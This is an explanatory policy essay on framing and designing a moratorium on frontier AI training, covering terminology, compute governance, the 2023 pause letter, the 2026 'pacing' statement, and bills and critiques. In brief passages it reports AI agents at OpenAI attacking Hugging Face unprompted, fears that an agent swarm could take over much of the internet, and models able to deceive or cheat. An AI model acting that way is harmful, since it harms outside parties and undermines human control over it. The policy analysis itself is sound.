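# How to frame and structure a moratorium on frontier AI training

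## What a training moratorium stops, and the words for it

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a suspension, by agreement or by law, of the large computations that produce the most capable AI systems. It lasts for a set time or until some condition is met. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, so the threshold rises whenever a company builds a more capable model. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Since then campaigners, legislators and, in 2026, the heads of AI companies have proposed measures under various names, which don't reliably indicate what the measures would do.

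### How developers make a frontier model

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, sets their values. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, an algorithm compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and this repeats over trillions of fragments. In an interview that The Decoder summarised in *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Claude's developer, Anthropic, said that pretraining can go on for months and uses tens of thousands of specialised chips.

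A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training changes the weights again to make it useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score the model's answers, and training favours whatever scores well. In other forms of reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems that a program can check, such as maths or coding problems, and training strengthens whatever led to a correct result. The model then goes through safety tests, some run by outside bodies. The next stage is inference, which means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. The weights no longer change, though a model that uses more computation on a hard question often answers it better.

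This division into stages matters for a moratorium because capability improvements increasingly come from post-training, a finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* checked four measures of capability for a change of pace. Three were consistent with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. Heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at inference arrived within the same few months, so the analysis cannot separate their effects. Even so, a moratorium on pretraining alone would let developers keep improving their existing models, perhaps for quite a while.

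### Why regulators look at chips

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Suppose a run takes 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run then needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or close to 8,000 years on one chip and about three months on 30,000 chips. The chips must exchange results constantly, so they need very fast connections. A cluster of this size also draws tens of megawatts. Such a run is hard to do in secret and impossible to do with ordinary office computers.

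*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three properties that distinguish computing power from data, algorithms and finished models as a target for regulation. Computing power is detectable because large runs need buildings and electricity, excludable because a government can withhold advanced chips through export controls and licences, and quantifiable because FLOP give a rough measure of what a model will be able to do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a small number of firms dominate several key steps in the supply of AI chips, so a rule needs to cover only a few suppliers. Algorithms are harder to contain because they can be copied onto a memory stick.

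Controlling chips is still an imperfect way to enforce a moratorium. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether limits must extend from pretraining to post-training and inference, and how many chips a monitoring regime would miss, since some may be among ordinary computers or inside military sites. Dangerous activities may also require less computation over time, in which case a regime that monitors only the largest clusters would cover less of the danger each year.

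### Stop, pause, slow down, redirect, ban

A stop ends an activity with no date for resuming it. Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, as quoted by Common Dreams in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A pause halts an activity just as completely, but temporarily. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

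In a slowdown, which the industry now calls "pacing", development continues under rules that limit how fast capabilities may rise. Amodei (2026) states in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His company's waiting period is a simple example. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

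Redirection moves staff, computing power and money from raising capabilities to safety research, safeguards and the study of existing models. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 until at least January 2027 and moved people to security and monitoring. By its own count, they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues there. A ban forbids something by law, usually with no end date. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that exceed human capabilities.

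A single measure can fit several of these categories. OpenAI said that in August it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". The slowdown included a complete two-week halt to one kind of training, and the company's largest planned run was on hold at the time. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources to safety. The same set of decisions could therefore be called a slowdown, a pause or a redirection.

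Amodei, by contrast, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but then describes a delay of at least six weeks to a pretraining run, which is a pause in one activity at one company. This is consistent because he objects to halting development as a whole, but anyone who goes by the word "pause" alone will misunderstand his position. In June 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when needed, whereas Anthropic had asked for the option to pause. The Decoder drew this contrast in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. It is not clear that the two requests differ in anything except wording.

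Surveys can help show which name audiences will support. Whether a measure would work depends on its design, so a rule with a popular name may still change nothing. A well-designed rule can also fail if people misunderstand what it is.

### The seven choices in any design

Whatever its name, a measure has a design only once somebody has settled seven things.

1. What it limits. The object may be training runs above a certain number of FLOP (a compute cap), all training, the use of new models in AI research, or capability itself. In late November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reported that the company suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for thresholds. OpenAI's chief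 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning.
2. What triggers it. A limit can start on a date, at a given size of run, after an incident, or when a model crosses a capability threshold, a measured level of ability beyond which extra safeguards or a stop become compulsory.
3. How long it lasts. The difference between 14 days and 90 is a difference of design even where everything else in two proposals is the same.
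4. What it exempts. Small models and medical uses are obvious candidates. Safety research is a harder one, because much of it involves training models, and a generous exemption would let ordinary development continue under another description.
5. Whom it binds. Amodei's plan begins with Anthropic alone, goes on to the frontier companies of democratic countries and ends with an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.
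6. How anyone checks compliance. Outsiders can count chips and watch power use. They can also work inside the company: Amodei proposes evaluators with access like that of employees, and cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks.
7. What ends it. This exit condition may be a date, a scientific finding or the decision of some authority. Under the OpenAI proposal the ceiling would rise as the industry grew more confident in its safety techniques, which leaves open who judges that confidence. Anthropic will extend its own delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so there the company is the judge.

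The choices constrain one another. A limit on very large pretraining runs is fairly easy to check from outside, for the reasons given above. A rule about what a company may do with a finished model on its own premises is much harder to check, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and doing AI research. A designer who chooses the second kind of limit has largely committed to on-site inspections.

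### Other things called an "AI moratorium"

In American politics the phrase has two other meanings besides a halt to training. One is a ban on state regulation of AI, which Republicans in Congress tried to impose for ten years through a provision in President Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. States would have had to choose between enforcing their AI laws and taking federal money for broadband, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who co-sponsored the amendment to remove the provision. The Senate removed it on July 1, 2025 (Reuters, *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill*, 2025).

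The "AI moratorium" that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove from Trump's tax bill would have suspended state regulation of AI and left development alone. That is nearly the opposite of a training moratorium, so it is a mistake to cite the vote as the Senate's rejection of one. The headline of Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* doesn't specify what the moratorium covered. The word "pause" is ambiguous too: Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called the same provision a "pause on state AI legislation". Amodei opposed the provision at the time, in an opinion piece that CNA reported in *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. He called ten years "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology moving so quickly.

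The other meaning of "moratorium" is a pause on building data centres. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first statewide moratorium on July 14, in place of a broader bill that would have stopped permits for a year for data centres expected to draw more than 20 megawatts. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* attributes the pauses mainly to concerns about energy use, electricity bills and the environment. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that a stricter law was on its way to Hochul's desk in early December.

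One data-centre bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, comes close to the subject of AI risk. Sanders introduced it in March 2026, and it would halt new construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Over some years this could limit the supply of computing power, but it would not stop training runs in existing data centres.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

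Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how a dangerous one might behave. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is AI's growing role in building AI, or recursive self-improvement. In its full form this would need no humans, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that it might raise the risk of losing control. In November METR, an independent research organisation, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Human researchers still control the work. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the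 conclusions harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, so a cap on the size of training runs would not have addressed the cause. Amodei's second reason is the summer's incidents, especially one in which AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. The attack did little harm, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

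## Calls to stop or slow training since 2023, and how each was received

### The six-month letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which is the part most people remember. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key actor, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange this quickly. In the meantime, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would oversee.

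In a less noticed sentence, the institute also asked that AI research and development "be refocused" on making existing systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal". Its requests to policymakers included liability for harm that AI causes, public money for technical safety research and the tracking of large pools of computing power. It denied wanting "a pause on AI development in general". Amodei said much the same about pacing three and a half years later.

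The institute based part of its argument on a recent OpenAI statement that at some point the most advanced efforts might need to agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The institute replied, "That point is now." OpenAI had therefore accepted a kind of pacing in principle before anyone in the industry used the word "pacing".

The institute counted 31,810 signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. The objectors had little in common. Altman complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Timnit Gebru, who studies the harms of present-day AI, and several other critics thought the letter sensationalist and said it drew attention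 away from current problems and toward a science-fiction future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, wanted an indefinite halt because he thought the safety problem might take decades to solve.

Altman had a point, because the institute did not specify in the letter how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4", though it later suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. It also didn't say who would decide, after six months, whether the new protocols were good enough.

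The pause never happened. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months of signing. On the letter's first anniversary, the institute pointed to the vast sums that companies had put into infrastructure for still larger models. However, Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", so the company the letter most obviously concerned may have gone part of the six months without a training run that the letter would have forbidden. He said this to correct an earlier draft of the letter, and nobody took it for compliance.

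### Campaigners ask for more

PauseAI, a campaign group that the Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, held street protests for a halt and changed the condition for ending it. The group wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe and the public can control them democratically. The halt would have no end date. Supporters see this as the point, while opponents can fairly call it a ban that might never lift. No government has adopted the proposal.

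In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which is much shorter than its "pause" letter and has a different target. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would not cover existing models, or larger ones that fall short of superintelligence. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported 29,000 signatories, including Wozniak, Richard Branson, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, put the number at over 50,000 and described the signatories as a bipartisan coalition. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted 134,015, more than four times as many as had signed the "pause" letter.

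The signature counts are weak evidence that "prohibition" is the more popular word. The statement is one sentence long and concerns machines that did not yet exist, so signing it committed nobody to stopping any work then under way. It also came after two more years of public worry about AI, and the counts don't measure the views of people who were never asked. The Center for AI Safety's headline called the measure a "moratorium", which is the more accurate term because a prohibition with conditions for lifting it is a suspension. Nobody has said how to establish that the conditions hold. There is no official record of scientific consensus, and the institute did not specify what share of the public would count as strong buy-in.

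### Anthropic asks for the option to pause

The first call from inside a leading company came on June 4, 2026, when Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about recursive self-improvement. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily ...", so that social institutions and safety research could keep up (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

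Having the option to pause does not commit anyone to using it, but several readers immediately missed this distinction. Fortune reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint—Recursive self-improvement* (2026) reprinted the passage about the option under a headline that described the company as calling for an "AI slowdown." Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) said that Anthropic had called on the world's major laboratories to slow down or temporarily stop.

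The Fudan commentary also questioned the timing. Days earlier, Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share offering at a valuation near $1 trillion. The suspicion is understandable, because a company about to sell shares has reason to look responsible and to make its product sound powerful. But it also has reason not to suggest to investors that its growth should stop.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made a sharper objection, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Howard argued that if a laboratory wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research and should let everybody else have it. The frontier would then, by definition, stay where it is, and no company would gain a dangerous lead. Anthropic was instead using its best model for its own research and, by Howard's account,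 intended to hinder others who tried the same. Howard opposes slowing down and wants the technology opened up as widely as possible. His proposal is still relevant to those who do want to slow down, because a leading company could give up this use of its model without waiting for a treaty. The 14-day waiting period that Anthropic later announced plans to test would be a small step in that direction.

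### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, about a week after the news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, that development might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They ask the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

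The statement calls for preparation but not for slowing development, either immediately or later, although some signatories wanted a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, commented that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". The statement is weaker than the 2023 letter in almost every respect. It has no duration, threshold or fallback, and it leaves others to decide when the tools should be used.

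The signatories included Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Of the first 1,134 signatories, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list by the GitHub user akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the "need to pace" AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

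Senior people signed at a much higher rate than their colleagues. Andrew Trask matched the names against staff numbers from LinkedIn, and Mowshowitz reproduced the result:

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of staff across the three companies signed within roughly a day. Musk's company was conspicuously absent. Anonymous signatures may complicate the count, and the figures don't separate people who refused to sign from people who never saw the statement.

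Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, attributed its success to deliberate drafting. The statement separates preparing to intervene from intervening, uses "pacing" instead of earlier words such as "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown", and does not specify how bad the danger might be. He approved of one clause being "maximally ambiguous on purpose". The signatories' own comments support his explanation. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". A colleague who signed as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping" and promised to fight to make sure that nobody pauses forever. Both could sign because the statement left their disagreement unresolved.

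Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a probable catastrophe, called the statement "softpedaling". He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement with the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that "security measures" and "oversight" would do much against a self-improving machine. Mowshowitz thought some of this criticism was too harsh but agreed that the wording understated the danger. Critics on the other side saw the statement as a step towards "international tyranny" or as a profit-seeking manoeuvre, although it called only for groundwork.

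The press reported the demand more accurately than in June. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the signatories wanted tools to slow development if that ever became necessary, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stated that the text did not call for a stop or a pause. The word "pacing" may have helped, because headline writers are unlikely to change it to "pause" by accident. The text was also much shorter than Anthropic's essay, which may have helped just as much.

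State lawmakers soon adopted the term. On September 4, the sponsors of what they described as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety wrote to the laboratories. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) hosts, they argued that coordinated efforts to pace the frontier were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The employees had addressed the government, so each group was asking the other to act first.

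### A ban in Congress

People outside the companies used stronger language. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In March, Sanders had presented a data-centre bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* called a "reasonable pause". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

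The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development in general, though its title does not distinguish the two measures. The pause would end once a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The regulator, a cabinet-level agency, would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and, if necessary, supervise the destruction of a superintelligence. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek international agreements with the same aims.

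The ban's reach depends on how it defines superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to systems that surpass human intelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It separately covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than surpassing it. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to be artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. If it is, the ban described in the summary could already cover a product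 on the market.

Sanders and Casar based part of their case on the companies' own promises. Their release quotes statements from 2025 in which Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if a model grew too dangerous for the available safeguards. It also quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling" of new models if they outpaced its precautions. The two lawmakers complained that the companies had taken no meaningful steps to honour these commitments. OpenAI had in fact paused some of its training in August, but only for two weeks and without any outside authority over when it resumed.

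Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a milder competing bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on the same Thursday. Common Dreams contrasted its voluntary standards for deploying AI agents with the powers that Sanders and Casar would give the government.

More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for an even broader measure, a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the title of the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Those terms cover the most capable systems everywhere, whether or not anyone considers them superintelligent, but an American statute could pause only developers within its reach.

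### Amodei's essay and the replies to it

Amodei's first policy essay that year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, was about the slowness of government. He compared political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he proposed slowing AI development.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work among its staff. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally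 difficult and would need government support. (Geoff Penington of OpenAI had named antitrust law as one obstacle when he signed the July statement.) Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers used the time well, and he wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

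Rival executives agreed within days. According to the news agency ANI, Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, while Musk posted only "Dario is right". Altman's endorsement was the stronger of the two because outsiders can check whether he keeps his pledge. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, held a similar view. That summer he had proposed a self-regulatory body for AI like FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026).

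Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. He treated the delay as evidence that companies can be trusted to make such decisions separately.

President Trump refused outright. He vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported at the end of September. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he reasoned that strict rules might slow American progress and let China close the gap. Although his administration rejected any general commitment to slow down, it was evidently willing to hold back particular models. In June, Ramzanali and Lenhart note, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House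 reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal talks.

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI "czar" and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He thought liability for defective products should discipline the companies, without a government body that approves models. He said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The companies, however, had said that none of them could realistically slow down alone, and liability helps with that only if courts can put a price on the danger before the worst has happened.

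### The quarrel over the November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published a second part, which outlined federal legislation with compulsory risk assessments and tests, resident evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further. Critics on both left and right then complained of "regulatory capture", which normally means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, but the two sides meant different things by it.

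Sacks had been making the charge for over a year. In October 2025, before anyone spoke of pacing, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring profile on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. In August 2026 he likened the FINRA idea to the Department of Motor Vehicles, with models waiting in line for tests, and called it a "repackaging" of what Amodei had always wanted.

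By the autumn, a bill that David Sacks described as written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. It classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported his objection in October. He repeated it on November 30, saying that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A start-up that only adapted an open model above the threshold would presumably inherit all the obligations too. "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious," he wrote in a post quoted in OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*.

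The arithmetic is right, and a threshold that low would catch companies nowhere near the frontier, but legislators could raise it to 10²⁷ FLOP and keep every one of Amodei's principles. Sacks had conceded in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". The Korean writer at OhmyNews questioned Amodei's motive more forcefully. Google had just released Gemini 4, which by some assessments beat Claude at coding, and Anthropic was now a listed company with more than $100 billion to repay for computing and data centres. A leader under that pressure would naturally want everyone to slow down. This is a good reason not to let Amodei draft the rules alone, but it does not show whether slower development would be safer.

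In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, published in the conservative *Washington Examiner* in September, Carney (2026) had already argued that "capture" was the wrong word, because an industry captures a regulator that somebody else set up, and here big business itself had originated the regulations.

Critics who wanted more regulation had different objections. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned that companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", because nobody can yet reliably tell what a given model may do. Common Dreams collected their response and several others. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI said that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Casar wrote: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He wanted a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control".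 His co-sponsor Sanders compared the situation to racing towards a cliff, where a driver hits the brakes rather than just easing up on the pedal.

Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI liked Amodei's essay but distrusted Anthropic. He said the company had backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would override certain state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophe was imminent. This appears to be the same draft that Sacks was attacking. If so, Sacks thought it would regulate far too many companies, while Bullock thought it would barely restrain the company that wrote it. Both could be right, since the number of companies a rule covers and the strength of the rule are separate choices. As a test, Bullock proposed that someone write the strong bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

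Congress had not settled the matter by December 2, when Ramzanali and Lenhart still described tests, evaluators and a FINRA for AI as ideas people had floated. They also raised an objection that neither camp had made, that rules for a handful of frontier companies, though perhaps necessary, would not change the data, cloud and search markets through which those companies hold their power.

### Did the new name win the companies over?

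Altman dismissed the pause letter in 2023 but helped to word the pacing statement in 2026. Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, but he now leads the campaign to slow down. The record doesn't show that the change of name from "pause" to "pacing" alone explains these different responses, because nearly everything else about the calls changed too.

The demands have become smaller since 2023. That year the institute wanted every laboratory to immediately stop a specified kind of training, while in July 2026 the signatories wanted a government to support work on some tools. Amodei proposes more than that in his essay, but his proposal would let training continue. An executive who refuses the 2023 demand and accepts the others may only be responding to how much he would have to give up under each.

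The models had also changed. Amodei likens a slowdown in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. People can misjudge why they changed their minds, but his explanation is plausible and has nothing to do with vocabulary. The attack on Hugging Face gave every company a concrete reason to worry days before the July statement appeared. Anthropic's share offering also gave its leaders commercial interests in the debate that they hadn't had three years before.

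Some people's reactions didn't depend on what the proposal was called. Musk signed the call for a "pause" and applauded the "pacing", while Sacks fought the policy under every name. The companies had long been willing to write "pause", "halt" and "stop" into their own safety policies, where they would decide when the condition was met. In 2023 they resisted an immediate pause on somebody else's timetable.

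Anthropic's June essay and the employees' July statement come closest to a controlled comparison. They appeared less than eight weeks apart and both sought an option for later use, but the essay used the words "slow or temporarily pause" and the statement used "pace". The statement won OpenAI's formal endorsement and signatures from several rival companies. The comparison is still poor, because the essay came from a single competitor on the eve of a share offering, the statement came from employees across the industry, and the Hugging Face attack happened between the two. OpenAI's leaders had also proposed an international body with the power to slow development in June, so they were already close to the statement's position. Mowshowitz's judgement that the choice of "pacing" helped people to sign is credible as the view of a close observer, but he named it as one of several drafting decisions,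 and their effects are hard to separate because they were all made at once.

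## The arguments for stopping, slowing or redirecting

People who worried about AI were once reluctant even to discuss slowing it down. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts in 2022, reported that the usual response to the suggestion was "of course not", after which the subject was dropped. Many of them believed that somebody might build a machine able to take over the world, yet thought it delusional to try to coordinate the people building it. AI Impacts held no firm view, but thought the naive first guess about whether to slow some AI research should be a strong "probably". The debate has since moved to what the extra time is for, how to get it and what to ask for in public.

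### What to do with the extra time

The case for redirection starts from a question that, according to Amodei, always hung over proposals for a pause: "what would you do with the extra time?" His argument goes like this:

1. A delay makes AI safer only if researchers use it to learn how to build and safeguard models.
2. In 2023 they could have learned little, because models were too weak to deceive or cheat to any serious degree.
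3. Today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong.
4. So developers should slow down now and spend the time on safety.

This framing of a slowdown gives researchers and companies something to do. A researcher can make an ordinary request for more staff and chips instead of opposing her colleagues by campaigning for a pause. Amodei adds that in a coordinated slowdown, developers would lose no commercial advantage and the United States would keep its full lead, so the people he needs to persuade would give up very little.

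Not every step of this argument holds, because researchers aren't the only people who can use a delay. A legislature could have set up a regulator in 2023 whether or not researchers had anything to learn from GPT-4, and Amodei himself counts public deliberation among the benefits of going slower. The second step is also open to dispute. In *Pause For Thought*, his 2023 account of a debate about pausing AI, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that a handful of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. He admitted that this was a tiny sample and wished somebody would do a proper survey.

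The third step also supports a complete halt, which Amodei doesn't want. If today's models really are an almost endless source of insight, researchers could keep studying them after developers stopped training new ones. His case for pacing instead of halting therefore depends on his other arguments, that delay postpones cures for diseases and may leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

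Redirection is also weak in practice because a company can adopt it without slowing anything. If it doubles both its safety staff and all its other staff, it can truthfully announce a record investment in safety while its models improve faster than before. In 2023, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signs as Gabe made a similar complaint about responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises stronger safeguards, or a pause, once its models reach certain capabilities. Leahy and Gabe said developers were using these policies to "safety-wash" scaling by suggesting that there was an acceptable way to carry on.

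Safety research can also make models more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly for safety, and it gave companies a product they could sell. A rule that exempts safety research would have exempted that work.

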